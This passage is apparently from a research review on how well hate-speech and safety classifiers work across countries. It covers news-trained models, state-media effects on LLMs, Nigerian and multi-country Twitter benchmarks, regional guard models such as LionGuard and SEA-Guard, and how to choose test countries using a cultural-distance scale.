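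Recent work on politics and moderation has mostly given models a political role in the prompt. Debevc and colleagues found that such roles had a modest effect on hate speech detection compared with the effects of model size and the group that the post targeted. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reports a clearer partisan pattern in two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Both were more sensitive to hate against the political side they were assigned, left or right. These results show that a model can apply different political standards when prompted to, but not that it would learn those standards from a month of news.

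### Predicting what an outlet's audience thinks

In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (2023), Chu, Andreas and colleagues asked whether a model trained on an outlet's news would answer survey questions like that outlet's audience. They trained each BERT model on about 384 articles, a week of coronavirus coverage from CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* or National Public Radio. They turned survey questions into sentences with a missing word, such as "necessary" or "unnecessary" in a sentence about closing most businesses. For each possible answer, they measured how much training on the news had raised its probability and compared this with the share of the outlet's audience who chose it.

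The adapted models' predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with people's answers, compared with 0.27 for BERT without the news. The adapted models therefore accounted for about 21% of the variation in the answers, and plain BERT for about 8%. As with the podcast models, part of this gain could have come from training on recent news of any kind. A stricter test of a media diet is whether models trained on Fox articles predict the views of Fox's audience better than models trained on CNN articles do.

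In a second study, on consumer confidence, the correlation was only 0.10. It was 0.38 for questions about how the national economy had changed, which people learn about largely from the news, and negative for questions about how their own circumstances had changed. Norms about insults and decency are probably more like personal circumstances in this respect, since people learn them from family, school and neighbours as well as from journalists. Chu and colleagues stress that they did not measure causes. Their results suggest that news contains information about public beliefs on the topics it covers, but do not show that it reflects a country's norms about harm.

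### An experiment with Chinese state media

The best evidence that a model can absorb a point of view as well as topics comes from research on propaganda. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared two models of word meaning, one trained on the censored Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike and the other on Chinese Wikipedia. The two associated very different adjectives with concepts such as democracy and equality. But the encyclopedias also differ in their writers and articles, so censorship may not be the only cause.

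Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, designed a closer comparison. They started from Llama 2, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, and gave separate copies extra training on one of three kinds of text:

- newspaper articles that the Chinese government had scripted
- other state-controlled news, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length
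- general Chinese web text of similar length

The team then trained every copy in the same way to follow English instructions. They asked the models 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when the question was in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. Since the matched news covered similar topics in the same years, the extra effect of the scripted articles probably came from how they were written. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles said it is a democracy, while the one trained on web text said it is an autocracy.

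National news could therefore plausibly teach a model attitudes as well as names. But scripted articles repeat the same phrases, which makes their message unusually easy to learn, whereas ordinary newspapers disagree with one another. Waight and colleagues also measured favourability towards a government, and a model could praise the Communist Party and still classify insults and threats exactly as before. None of their models was then trained on thousands of moderation labels, as a classifier would be, and that training may move a model back towards the labellers' standards.

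### Testing a model's values with survey questions

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, show why a developer couldn't rely on a values survey to show that a model has learned local norms. They put ten survey questions to 12 models from the United States, Europe, China and a Saudi-Chinese project, and tried to place each model on the Inglehart-Welzel map. They varied the prompt's wording and tone (neutral, friendly or combative), and repeated one prompt ten times to see how much the answers changed by chance.

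For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across prompts) / spread between models

Each spread is a standard deviation. A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers exceeds the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 model-question pairs that could be scored. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11.

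Nguyen and Ahmad get the 42% by adding the two kinds of noise, which they describe as a conservative upper bound. Treating the two as independent and taking the usual square root of the sum of their squares leaves about a third of the pairs above 1.

The "signal" also measures how much answers differ between models, not between countries. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer, the signal would be close to zero and even slight noise would push the ratio above 1, although the shared answer might be far from any Kenyan's. Large differences between models can keep the ratio low even when a model's answers are unstable. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its original answer in 25 of 29 rewordings, but its ratio was only 0.57 because the models differed so much from one another.

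All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, from American, European and Chinese developers, fell in the half of the map associated with self-expression values, which includes most Western countries. Nguyen and Ahmad write that the result also holds for the Saudi-Chinese origin, but the only such model is AceGPT, which their table gives no position. AceGPT, which its developers had trained further on Arabic text, gave no usable answer to the question about national pride in any of the 30 versions of the prompt, so its coordinates are undefined.

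Nguyen and Ahmad then filled the gap with the midpoint of the scale, purely as an illustration. This put AceGPT nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe and not close to any Arab country. They take this as a sign that Arabic training had not moved the model towards Arab values, but that conclusion is too strong. AceGPT also gave usable answers to the question about God in only four of 30 versions, and they did not compare it with the same model before its Arabic training, which may have been even further from Arab countries.

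All the questions were also in English. Waight and colleagues found the largest effects when they questioned a model in the language of its extra training, so English questions may miss much of what AceGPT learned from Arabic. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether local text teaches local values. But it shows that a few survey answers aren't enough to establish that a model reflects Kenyan or Arab values, and that a developer would do better to check the classifier's decisions on actual posts.

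### Whose voice national news carries

Even a model that learned norms perfectly from news would learn them from the people who write and select it. The podcast models learned from English-language news. In countries such as India, Malaysia and Kenya, English-language outlets tend to serve readers who are more educated and more urban than average, so the WEIRD sampling problem could recur within countries that are not WEIRD.

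Some English-language news isn't written for local readers. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million articles by state media (outlets that governments own, fund or heavily influence) from the web text that developers use to train language models. They found 3.75 million pages from South African state media in English and only about 21,000 in other languages, though most South Africans speak another language at home. The gap is partly an artefact, because the dataset leaves out languages with few web pages. In a separate test, the team let models consult a country's state media before answering questions about territorial disputes. The articles moved the answers towards that country's claims, and English-language articles for foreign readers had the strongest effect.

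Chan and colleagues also selected for popularity by keeping the articles that had spread most on social media. This probably favours scandal, conflict and the tastes of people who share news, and small minorities will rarely decide which articles spread furthest. *Mod-Guide* (2026) describes a different source of local knowledge. Its system gives feedback on insensitive speech about Indigenous and religious minorities, using a language model that retrieves material from a collection drawn from those communities.

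Where the government controls the press, news may record what people are allowed to print. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) gives this as one reason for filtering the Russian training data of a European language model. Russia restricted what it calls LGBT propaganda well before the model was built, and widened the ban in 2023. The paper argues that Russian text on the subject reflects the legal suppression of other views rather than a natural consensus. A classifier trained on such text might treat an ordinary post about a gay couple as harmful, and a developer could mistake this for sensitivity to Russian culture.

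Choosing independent outlets reduces this problem but may not remove it. Schlessinger and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media*, traced how quotations spread between outlets. They estimate that state media caused about 24% of the repetitions when other Russian outlets repeated a quotation it had used. The figure was similar for Radio Echo Moscow, an independent station.

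Collecting articles from existing web archives can make matters worse. Li and colleagues found that outlets under government control supplied 39% of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise occurred because independent publishers blocked the programs that collect web pages. State media made up only about 0.2% of all English pages in 2025, so the effect on a general English model is probably small. But state media supplied 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. A developer who built a media diet from the same archives would use mostly state media for some countries.

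### Control models that could settle the question

Comparing existing models from different countries won't show what news contributes. Buyl and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, point out that a model's region affects its training text, its languages and its moderation policies all at once. A better test would train several copies of one model that differ only in their news. For Kenya, one could use these four:

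| Extra training text | Kenyan names and events | Kenyan phrasing and editorial judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan news | Yes | Yes |
| British articles about Kenya | Yes | No |
| British articles about Britain | No | No |
| Articles from many countries | A little | A little |

Each copy should get the same number of articles, of similar length, from the same dates and on the same topics, such as elections, crime and sport. All four should then train on the same labels in the same order. The test posts must come from Kenya and be labeled by Kenyans.

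If all four copies do equally well and beat a copy trained without news, the benefit comes from recent text in general, and a platform could use the same articles everywhere. If Kenyan news and British articles about Kenya help equally, and more than the other two sources, the model has mainly learned names and events. The results would suggest that the Kenyan press adds something of its own only if Kenyan news helps more than British coverage of the same events.

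That advantage could still come from familiarity with local phrasing. Researchers could check this by showing British raters the test posts with a short note explaining the local terms and references. Baumard and Sperber proposed a similar check for the Ultimatum Game. If the note brings British and Kenyan raters into agreement, their earlier disagreement came from misunderstanding. Norms are the likelier explanation when most raters in the two countries still disagree about a post. On such posts, a model that has learned Kenyan norms should match the Kenyan ratings more often than the copy trained on British coverage does.

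The news should also come from several periods. Feng and colleagues found that most of their models ended up further from the political centre when trained on text from after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 than on text from before it. The number of labels should vary too. If the advantage of Kenyan news disappears once the classifier has a few thousand Kenyan labels, a platform that can afford those labels has little reason to train on the news.

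## Accuracy in countries missing from the training data

Classifiers often do badly in countries that supplied none of their training data, but researchers have measured this in few places, and part of the apparent loss of accuracy comes from test design. The best evidence of a real loss is from Nigeria, where a model trained on American labels was almost useless, and about 4,000 Nigerian labels made the same model much better. In India, however, a general American classifier did far better than those made for the country. Many of the models in these studies are now obsolete, so comparisons between them are more informative than their scores.

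### Where hate speech datasets come from

*From Languages to Geographies* covers 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages. English accounts for 39% of them, down from 100% in 2016. For Twitter datasets in English, Arabic and Spanish, the researchers used tweet coordinates or profile locations to find out which countries the users lived in.

| Language | Where most authors lived | Countries with few authors for their number of speakers | Posts with a known location |
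|---|---|---|---|
| English | United States, United Kingdom | India, Nigeria, Pakistan | 8% |
| Arabic | Jordan | Egypt, Algeria, Iraq | 52% |
| Spanish | Chile, Spain | Colombia, Venezuela, Peru | 27% |

Australia and Canada also had more authors in the English datasets than expected for their populations. These two countries, together with the United States and the United Kingdom, supplied nearly all of Chan and colleagues' podcast labels.

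Part of the imbalance arises because Twitter's users are not spread evenly across the world, and the rest comes from researchers' choices. Jordan has the largest share of the Arabic data mainly because the team behind the biggest Arabic dataset looked for users there, and Chile is prominent in the Spanish data because one team searched for Chilean slang. Both teams meant to study a particular country, whereas researchers who built English datasets hardly ever mentioned one.

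The exact shares for English are uncertain because 92% of the posts have no known location. Some tweets had disappeared from Twitter, many users gave no location, and people in some countries may be more willing to say where they live than people in others.

Even less is known about the raters. None of the English datasets reported where both its texts and its raters came from. About two thirds of the Arabic and Spanish datasets reported both, and the two origins at least partly matched. English datasets often named only the website where the researchers hired raters. In one of them, 48% of the raters were Venezuelan. A classifier trained on English data may therefore have learned from mostly American posts but not from American judgements of them.

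### A test on random Nigerian tweets

*NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro et al., 2024) tests how such classifiers perform in a country with little data. The researchers collected tweets by 2.8 million users in Nigeria and hired four Nigerian raters, one each from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups. Three of the four labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and all three agreed on 90% of the tweets.

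The team found the 4,012 training tweets by searching for keywords and then using a model to pick out likely cases. One test set consisted of 1,965 tweets that the team's models had scored as most likely to be hateful, and half of them were. The other was a random sample of about 30,000 tweets, of which 49 were hateful.

The team measured average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall. Unlike AUROC, it depends on how common harmful content is. A classifier that ranked tweets at random would have an average precision close to the share of hateful tweets, so about 50% on the high-scoring tweets and 0.16% on the randomly sampled ones.

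| Labels used for training | Model | High-scoring tweets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| American posts | XLM-T | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| Nigerian tweets about Fulani herdsmen | XLM-T | 68.9% | 3.3% |
| Nigerian tweets about protests and an election | XLM-T | 63.7% | 1.9% |
| The new Nigerian training set | XLM-T | 84.5% | 22.5% |
| The new Nigerian training set | BERTweet | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| Not public | Perspective API | 60.2% | 4.3% |
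| None (prompt only) | GPT-3.5 | 60.3% | 3.1% |

The models in the first four rows all start from XLM-T, which had already been trained on tweets in many languages, so the differences between them come from the labelled data. When trained on American labels, XLM-T did little better than chance on the high-scoring tweets.

Nationality explains only part of the gap. The same raters labelled both the new training set and the tests under the same guidelines, so models trained on that set had an advantage over any model that had learned a different definition of hate. Models trained on the two older Nigerian datasets, which covered fewer topics, lacked this advantage. They still beat the model trained on American labels, but by much less. A developer who bought Nigerian data without checking what it covered might gain very little.

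Some errors are due to covariate shift. The Hausa for "how are you" includes a word spelled like an antisemitic slur in American English, and the model trained on American posts gave very high scores to tweets containing the greeting. Anyone who knows Hausa would see that the greeting is harmless, but American training data would hardly ever contain it.

### Curated tests and rare hate

The table also shows that BERTweet scored 88.5% on the high-scoring tweets and 34.0% on the random ones, although the country, the raters and the model were the same. Most of this gap is probably due to prevalence.

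Tonneau and colleagues estimate that moderators who reviewed the 1% of Nigerian tweets with the highest classifier scores would find 60% of the hateful ones. About 160 of every 100,000 tweets would be hateful, so moderators would find 96 hateful tweets among the 1,000 they reviewed, a precision of about 10%. In a typical English research dataset, 31% of posts are hateful. If the classifier caught the same share of hateful posts there and wrongly flagged the same share of acceptable ones, it would catch 18,600 hateful posts out of 100,000 posts and wrongly flag about 625, a precision of 97%.

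The same thing would happen with American tweets, of which roughly 0.5% are hateful. A developer who compared a model's score on a curated American dataset with its score on random Nigerian tweets would therefore see an enormous drop even if the model worked equally well in both countries. Prevalence can't explain why models trained on Nigerian labels score higher in the table than those trained on American ones, because every model in a column was tested on the same tweets.

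The random sample is also limited because it contains only 49 hateful tweets. Missing five more would lower recall by about ten percentage points. However, the models ranked in broadly the same order on all the tests, which makes the main result more credible.

### Nigerian news and Nigerian tweets

The project also provides evidence on whether training on national news helps. Several of its models started from XLM-R, a multilingual model, and trained on different unlabelled text before training on the same Nigerian labels.

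| Extra text before the labels | Average precision on random tweets |
|---|---|
| None | 22.1% |
| News in Nigerian Pidgin | 19.1% |
| 198 million tweets in many languages | 22.5% |
| 198 million Nigerian tweets | 33.1% |

Training on Nigerian tweets helped, but training on Nigerian news led to a small drop that is within the margin of error. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that news differs too much in style from social media. They also note that only a small share of Nigerian tweets are in Pidgin, an English-based creole, so news in standard Nigerian English might have done better. Even so, the result is discouraging, and this is a closer test of a media diet than anything in the podcast study because the labels were the same for every model.

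This doesn't show that the model learned Nigerian norms from the tweets, as it may have learned only Nigerian slang. BERTweet, which was trained mainly on English-language tweets with no particular focus on Nigeria, did just as well, though some of those tweets probably came from Nigeria, where 77% of tweets are in English.

### One day on Twitter in four countries

Results from Nigeria alone can't show whether it is unusual. In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore drew random samples from all tweets posted on 21 September 2022. They took 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English, for a total of 240,000. Three raters labelled each tweet, using the same guidelines for every language and country.

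Scores were low almost everywhere: across models, languages and countries, average precision was 40% on existing research datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Much of the error was unrelated to geography. In an average sample, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets were offensive but not hateful.

The table below shows the results for the four countries. Ranking tweets at random would give an average precision roughly equal to the share of tweets that are hateful, so the fourth column divides Perspective's average precision by that share.

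| Country | Hateful share | Perspective API | Perspective relative to chance | Best open classifier for the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5% | 12.3% | about 25 times | 9.8% |
| India | 1.7% | 42.9% | about 25 times | 7.8% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 8.6% | about 30 times | 30.9% |
| Kenya | 0.16% | 9.1% | about 60 times | none available |

Relative to chance, Perspective, an American product, does about as well in India as in the United States. Its uncorrected score is far higher in India, but hate was more than three times as common in the Indian sample. Its results for Nigeria and Kenya don't look worse than those for the United States either. The correction for chance is rough, and Kenya had only 31 hateful tweets, so its figure could easily be wrong by a wide margin. Still, these results give no sign that Perspective does best in its home country.

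That is evidence against a simple version of the WEIRD argument, in which accuracy falls with distance from the United States. The evidence is weaker than it would be for a model with known training data, because Google has not published what Perspective was trained on, and the training data may include posts from all four countries.

Local classifiers had mixed results. In Nigeria, the best open local classifier scored 30.9%, more than three times Perspective's 8.6%. Tonneau and colleagues point out that their guidelines drew on the definition used to train that classifier, so some of its lead may come from a shared definition of hate. In India, the best local classifier scored only 7.8%, well below Perspective and below Llama 3.1, a small general model not specially trained for the task.

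One explanation is that a dataset's topics matter more than its size. In the Indian sample, 41% of the hate was about religion, mostly against Muslims, and existing Indian datasets cover religious hate fairly well. Political hate was common in the United States, but few English datasets focus on it. Across the 12 samples, average precision had a correlation of 0.76 with how closely the targets in research datasets matched those of actual hate, but it did not rise significantly with the number of labelled posts. With so few samples, and no adjustment for prevalence, India alone could account for much of this correlation. The explanation is still plausible. If it is right, the problem is covariate shift, because the training data rarely included the kinds of attack that people actually posted.

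Existing models did less well in the comparison between languages. The best classifier for each language averaged 23.1% on five European languages and 9.3% on Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish, although English, at 10.1%, did no better than Arabic. Turkish was the hardest language. Moderators who reviewed the highest-scoring 10% of Turkish tweets would find only 40% of the hateful ones, compared with 70% to 90% in most of the other samples. The best model available for Turkish was Perspective, which did not officially support the language.

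### Separating unfamiliar text from different judgements

Neither Twitter project can show how much accuracy a classifier loses to concept shift, because the posts, the raters and often the guidelines all change between training and testing. A wrong score may come from misreading the post or from applying another country's standard.

Transfer between varieties of Spanish raises the same difficulty. Castillo-López and colleagues found that hate speech detectors don't transfer fully from one variety to another. The raters of their own dataset were all Latin American, so if a detector did worse on tweets from one region, the cause could not be disagreement between raters from Spain and Latin America. It would have to be the text or a different share of hateful tweets. The other three datasets had their own labeling guidelines and shares of hate speech, so a drop in performance between datasets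 could have several causes.

Some words produce concept shift. *From Languages to Geographies* gives the example of an abbreviation of "Pakistani" that is neutral in Pakistan and a racial slur in the United Kingdom. A classifier that learned the word from British posts would flag harmless posts from Pakistan.

To measure the effect on accuracy, researchers need people in several countries to label the same posts. Lee and colleagues came close to this when they tested GPT-4, which matched American labels about six percentage points more often than Singaporean ones. The texts were the same, so the gap must come from the labels, though differences in how the raters were recruited may have contributed to it.

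### Classifiers built for Singapore and the Arab world

Developers have also built classifiers for particular regions. Foo and Khoo (2024), in *LionGuard*, describe one that the Singapore government's technology agency made for Singlish, an English creole with words from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. FanarGuard, the filter for Arabic and English chatbots, and CultureGuard, which the chip maker NVIDIA trained on rewritten English examples, have similar aims. The three teams got their labels in different ways:

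| Model | Who labelled the training data | Who labelled the test data | Tests outside the target region |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard | Three American language models | The same three models | None |
| FanarGuard | Four language models | Three bilingual raters, for the cultural test | General safety tests only, in English and Arabic |
| CultureGuard | Existing English labels, checked by four language models | Its own process, plus labels from existing tests | Eleven more languages, but no test of another country's norms |

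Foo and Khoo collected comments from Singaporean forums and had GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and PaLM 2 label 138,000 of them. Their prompt explained local slang, such as "ceca", a slur for Indians that comes from the name of a trade agreement. They trained a classifier on the comments where all three models agreed. Its average precision was 81.9%, compared with 67.5% for OpenAI's moderation service, 58.8% for Perspective and 45.9% for Meta's LlamaGuard.

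These figures show that LionGuard matched the three models' labels better than its rivals did, but they are weaker evidence that it matches Singaporeans' judgments. Most of the unsafe comments fell into a "toxic" category covering rudeness and profanity, and neither OpenAI's service nor LlamaGuard had an equivalent category. Their lower scores therefore reflect different rules as well as missed local slang.

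Foo and Khoo had 95 local workers check the labels, with three workers rating each of about 12,000 comments. All three agreed on whether a comment was safe in only 52.9% of cases. When the workers were unanimous and the models were too, the workers and models gave the same answer 94.1% of the time. Those comments were only 28% of the total, and presumably the easiest ones. The models had also labelled just 6% of the full dataset unsafe, so high agreement was likely anyway. The workers called more comments unsafe than the models did, which may mean the labels are too lenient by Singaporean standards.

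FanarGuard's cultural test is better in this respect because people labelled it, scoring 1,448 answers from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted Arab norms. The best version of the filter differed from the raters' mean score by 0.79 points on average, which Fatehkia and colleagues compare with a gap of 0.80 between the raters themselves. However, they measured the filter against the average of three raters and each rater against the average of only the other two, which is noisier and so harder to match. On a measure of consistency where 1 is full agreement, the filter scored 0.54 and the raters 0.64, so the filter probably agrees with people somewhat less than they agree with one another.

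The same test gives some evidence that local training changes models' answers. The raters scored between 30% and 37% of answers from general-purpose chatbots below three, but only about 20% of answers from two Arabic chatbots.

### Guard models in Southeast Asia

For *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), native speakers in seven Southeast Asian countries wrote or checked prompts to chatbots, each in English and a local language. Some prompts mention local festivals or public figures but are plainly safe or plainly harmful. Others ask for content that encourages something people in the country should not do, so classifying them correctly requires knowledge of the local norm. Four annotators judged each prompt of this second kind.

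The same team then built its own classifier for the region. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*, trained it on 870,000 artificial examples per language, which other language models had written and labelled. They compared it with a range of existing guard models, including these:

| Model | Made for | Plain prompts, English | Plain prompts, local languages | Local norms, English | Local norms, local languages |
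|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard 12B | Southeast Asia | 99.5% | 99.0% | 59.7% | 61.7% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | General use | 98.0% | 96.0% | 58.7% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | General use | 98.7% | 98.0% | 54.2% | 47.6% |
| LlamaGuard 4 12B | General use | 94.6% | 84.7% | 46.0% | 32.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | General use | 95.3% | 86.4% | 45.5% | 40.3% |
| LionGuard 2 | Singapore | 95.8% | 78.5% | 46.7% | 41.9% |

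The models handled unfamiliar names and places well when the intent was clear, but did much worse on local norms, even in English. In the 2025 tests, they averaged about 88% on general safety prompts in English and 52% on English prompts about local norms. Switching from English to a local language lowered scores by only another five or six points, with Tamil and Burmese the most difficult.

The drop of 36 points overstates how much culture matters. Only 22% of the prompts about local norms counted as harmful, compared with 58% of the general ones, and that difference alone lowers average precision. If a model's scores for harmful and safe prompts formed two bell curves of equal width, an average precision of 88% at the higher share would fall to about 65% at the lower one. Culture and doubtful labels would then account for the remaining drop of roughly 13 points. Annotators marked more than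 half of the prompts about local norms as "sensitive", often because they could not agree, and Tasawong and colleagues counted all of these as safe. A model therefore lost points for flagging one of them, even though some local people would have flagged it too.

SEA-Guard was the best of the dedicated guard models, but only slightly better than ShieldGemma, a larger model from Google. In the 2025 tests, Google's general chat model Gemma 3 27B, given only a list of harm categories, did better than both on these prompts, scoring 65.8% in English and 65.3% in local languages. SEA-Guard was better at judging chatbots' answers, scoring 75.4% to Gemma's 68.9% in English, with a wider lead in local languages. Local examples therefore seem to help, though a more capable general model can sometimes make up for not having them.

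LionGuard 2, the successor to Singapore's classifier, did worse than ShieldGemma in every column. Its small size may be part of the reason, but being built for one country in the region evidently gave it no advantage across the others.

### Telling a model which country it is judging

A simpler approach is to tell a general model to apply a country's norms. Tasawong and colleagues tried this with three chat models, using prompts about local norms. The instruction slightly lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. It raised the scores of SEA-LION, a version of Gemma trained on much more Southeast Asian text, by 3.5 points in English and 7.3 in local languages. SEA-LION had no special safety training for the region, so this is some evidence that a model can learn something about norms from ordinary local text and apply it when asked. However, this is only one model, and its training text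 included far more than a month of news.

An instruction of this kind could also make a model stricter about everything. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that judge AI-generated images in six regional settings, checks for this with a control set of ordinary harmful prompts. If the model's scores rise just as much on the control set, it has become stricter in general rather than recognising a local harm.

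Models may also fail to apply a norm that they can identify when asked. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading chat models on cultural sensitivities in ten countries. When asked about a sensitivity directly, the models identified it 83.2% of the time on average. When the same sensitivity was part of a larger task, the figure fell to 49.9%, and every model did worse. The study didn't test moderation classifiers, but they also have to detect problems that nobody has pointed out. Asking a classifier about Kenyan customs would therefore be a poor substitute for testing it on Kenyan posts.

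### A new language is not a new country

*CultureGuard* makes the strongest claim that classifiers transfer. It reports that a model trained on nine languages performed comparably on languages it had not seen during fine-tuning. Transfer was much better when the training data covered at least four languages. If the result holds, a company does not need to collect safety labels in every language its users speak.

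It is much weaker evidence about countries. The eleven additional languages were Italian, Korean, Dutch, Czech, Danish, Finnish, Hebrew, Portuguese, Polish, Russian and Swedish. Most are European, and none is mainly spoken in Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. The underlying model, Llama 3.1, was already multilingual, so the fine-tuning had to teach it what counts as unsafe but not how to read Italian.

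Translated tests also tend to keep the label of the English original. A request for help robbing a house, for example, is harmful in both English and Danish. Passing such a test shows that a model can recognise the same request in another language, but not that its judgements match those of Danes where Danes and Americans differ. In the Southeast Asian results, by contrast, models handled local norms poorly even in English, their strongest language.

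CultureGuard tried to adapt its examples to each culture as well as translate them. In the Indian version, for example, a request for jokes about Jews became a request for jokes about Sardars, a term for Sikh men. CultureGuard kept a rewritten example only if a majority of four language models gave it the same label as the original.

This filter removes concept shift along with mistakes. If a remark is acceptable in the United States but its closest Indian equivalent is offensive, the label changes and the filter discards the example. The filtered part of CultureGuard's own test therefore contains only examples where the models gave both versions the same label, safe or harmful. Cultural rewriting raised the average score across eight tests from 81.7 with plain translation to 82.8. Such tests contain few or no posts that Indians and Americans judge differently, so they could not show a larger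 benefit on those posts.

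## Choosing countries, content and raters for a test

Testing whether a moderation classifier works in a new country requires posts from that country, labels from people who live there, and enough harmful posts to tell a good result from a bad one. Few existing tests have all three, partly because researchers tend to start with whatever labelled data they can get. A sounder approach is to start with the countries where the platform will use the model.

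### Where the model will be used

Before collecting any data, the developer should write down the setting and the standard for a correct label, for example "English-language podcasts heard in Nigeria, judged by the platform's hate speech policy". Podcasts heard in Nigeria may include many made in the United States or Britain. A developer who worries about offending listeners should therefore choose content by the audience's country, while one who worries that the model misunderstands Nigerian English should choose it by the speaker's country. The standard could instead be local norms or human rights, but the developer should commit to it before seeing any scores, to avoid favouring the one on which the model did best.

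The next step is to list countries by number of users. A country with few users may still be worth including if mistakes there would be especially dangerous, for instance during a civil war.

The list should also include countries that differ a lot from the ones that supplied the training data. *Many Labs 2* used the sites that were available, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that 91% of its samples came from countries within 0.15 of the United States on a scale of cultural distance. About a fifth of the countries on the original version of that scale are at least 0.15 away, including China, Indonesia and Pakistan. Choosing test countries because labelled posts from them already exist would probably produce a similar bias.

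### Measuring cultural distance

The scale comes from Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*. It adapts the fixation index, which population geneticists use to measure how much two populations differ. Survey questions take the place of genes, and answers take the place of gene variants. For one question and two countries of equal weight, the distance is

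distance = (*H*ₜ − *H*ᵍ) / *H*ₜ

where *H*ᵍ is the probability that two random people from the same country give different answers, and *H*ₜ is the same probability for two people from the combined population.

Suppose 70% of people in country A and 40% in country B agree with a statement. Two people from A will differ 42% of the time and two from B 48%, so the average, *H*ᵍ, is 0.45. In the combined population 55% agree, so *H*ₜ is 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.495. The distance is (0.495 − 0.45)/0.495, or about 0.09. It would be 0 if the two countries answered in the same proportions and 1 if everyone in A agreed and everyone in B disagreed.

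Muthukrishna and colleagues averaged this over questions about values, beliefs and behaviour in the World Values Survey, using answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries between 2005 and 2014. They merged "strongly agree" with "agree" because people in some countries choose extreme answers more readily than in others. India's distance from the United States is 0.093, roughly what one would get if 70% of people in one country and 40% in the other agreed on every question. Egypt is the furthest from the United States, at 0.234.

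The table shows how a tester might use the scale for Chan and colleagues' podcast models, considering only countries where many people use English.

| Country | Distance from the US | What it supplied to the podcast models |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | News and labels |
| Australia | 0.035 | News and labels |
| Singapore | 0.038 | Nothing |
| United Kingdom | 0.046 | News and labels |
| New Zealand | 0.053 | Nothing |
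| South Africa | 0.076 | News, very few labels |
| India | 0.093 | News, very few labels |
| Malaysia | 0.125 | News, very few labels |
| Nigeria | 0.130 | News, very few labels |
| Philippines | 0.144 | Nothing |
| Ghana | 0.153 | Nothing |
| Pakistan | 0.178 | Nothing |

All the accuracy tests of those models used content from the United States and the three other countries that supplied labels, so they covered distances only up to 0.046. Adding New Zealand, the Philippines and Pakistan, which the models never trained on, would extend that range almost fourfold. Testing only in English also makes the results easier to interpret, because a low score in Pakistan could not be due to a change of language, although it could still be due to local slang.

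The scale has some support beyond the survey. In countries further from the United States on the scale, people tend to return fewer lost wallets (a correlation of −0.53 for wallets without money), and United Nations diplomats from those countries tended to leave more parking tickets unpaid in New York (0.40). The distances also barely depend on any particular question. When Muthukrishna and colleagues dropped a random half of the questions, the new distances correlated at 0.95 with the originals.

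But nobody has shown that the scale predicts how people judge offensive posts, and some of its values look odd for that purpose. Norway is as far from the United States as Malaysia is, and Singapore is closer than the United Kingdom is. A tester who chose only by distance could pick Norway and miss norms about religion or ethnicity that matter far more for moderation. The tester can calculate distances from a subset of questions, such as those on religion, but has to decide which questions are relevant.

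Two countries can also be about equally far from a third but much farther from each other. Sweden and Colombia are both a little over 0.1 from the United States but 0.26 from each other, so a test that included only Sweden would be a poor guide to Colombia. The test countries should be far from one another as well as from the training countries. When several countries supplied the training data, the relevant distance is to the nearest of them. An online tool from the same team can calculate it.

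The national figures don't show the large regional differences within some countries. Regions of India are on average 0.11 apart, more than India as a whole is from the United States, while American regions are only 0.01 apart. A sample from Mumbai and Delhi may therefore represent India much less well than a sample from two American cities represents the United States.

Finally, the data are old and incomplete. Germany's distance from the United States is 0.080 in the original scale but 0.069 in the version that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues updated with newer survey answers. Kenya, one of the ten podcast regions, is missing from the original. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues filled such gaps by averaging the values of a country's neighbours, but concede that history, language and institutions would give a better estimate. A tester can use the scale to avoid choosing five countries that all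 resemble the United States, but it isn't good enough to decide between Ghana and the Philippines.

### Countries that stay out of training

The developer should hold out some of the test countries, which means using none of their data before the final test. For the podcast models, holding out Pakistan would mean excluding Pakistani news from the first round of training, Pakistani moderators' written explanations from the second and their labels from the third. The developer would also have to choose the threshold for flagging a post without looking at Pakistani posts.

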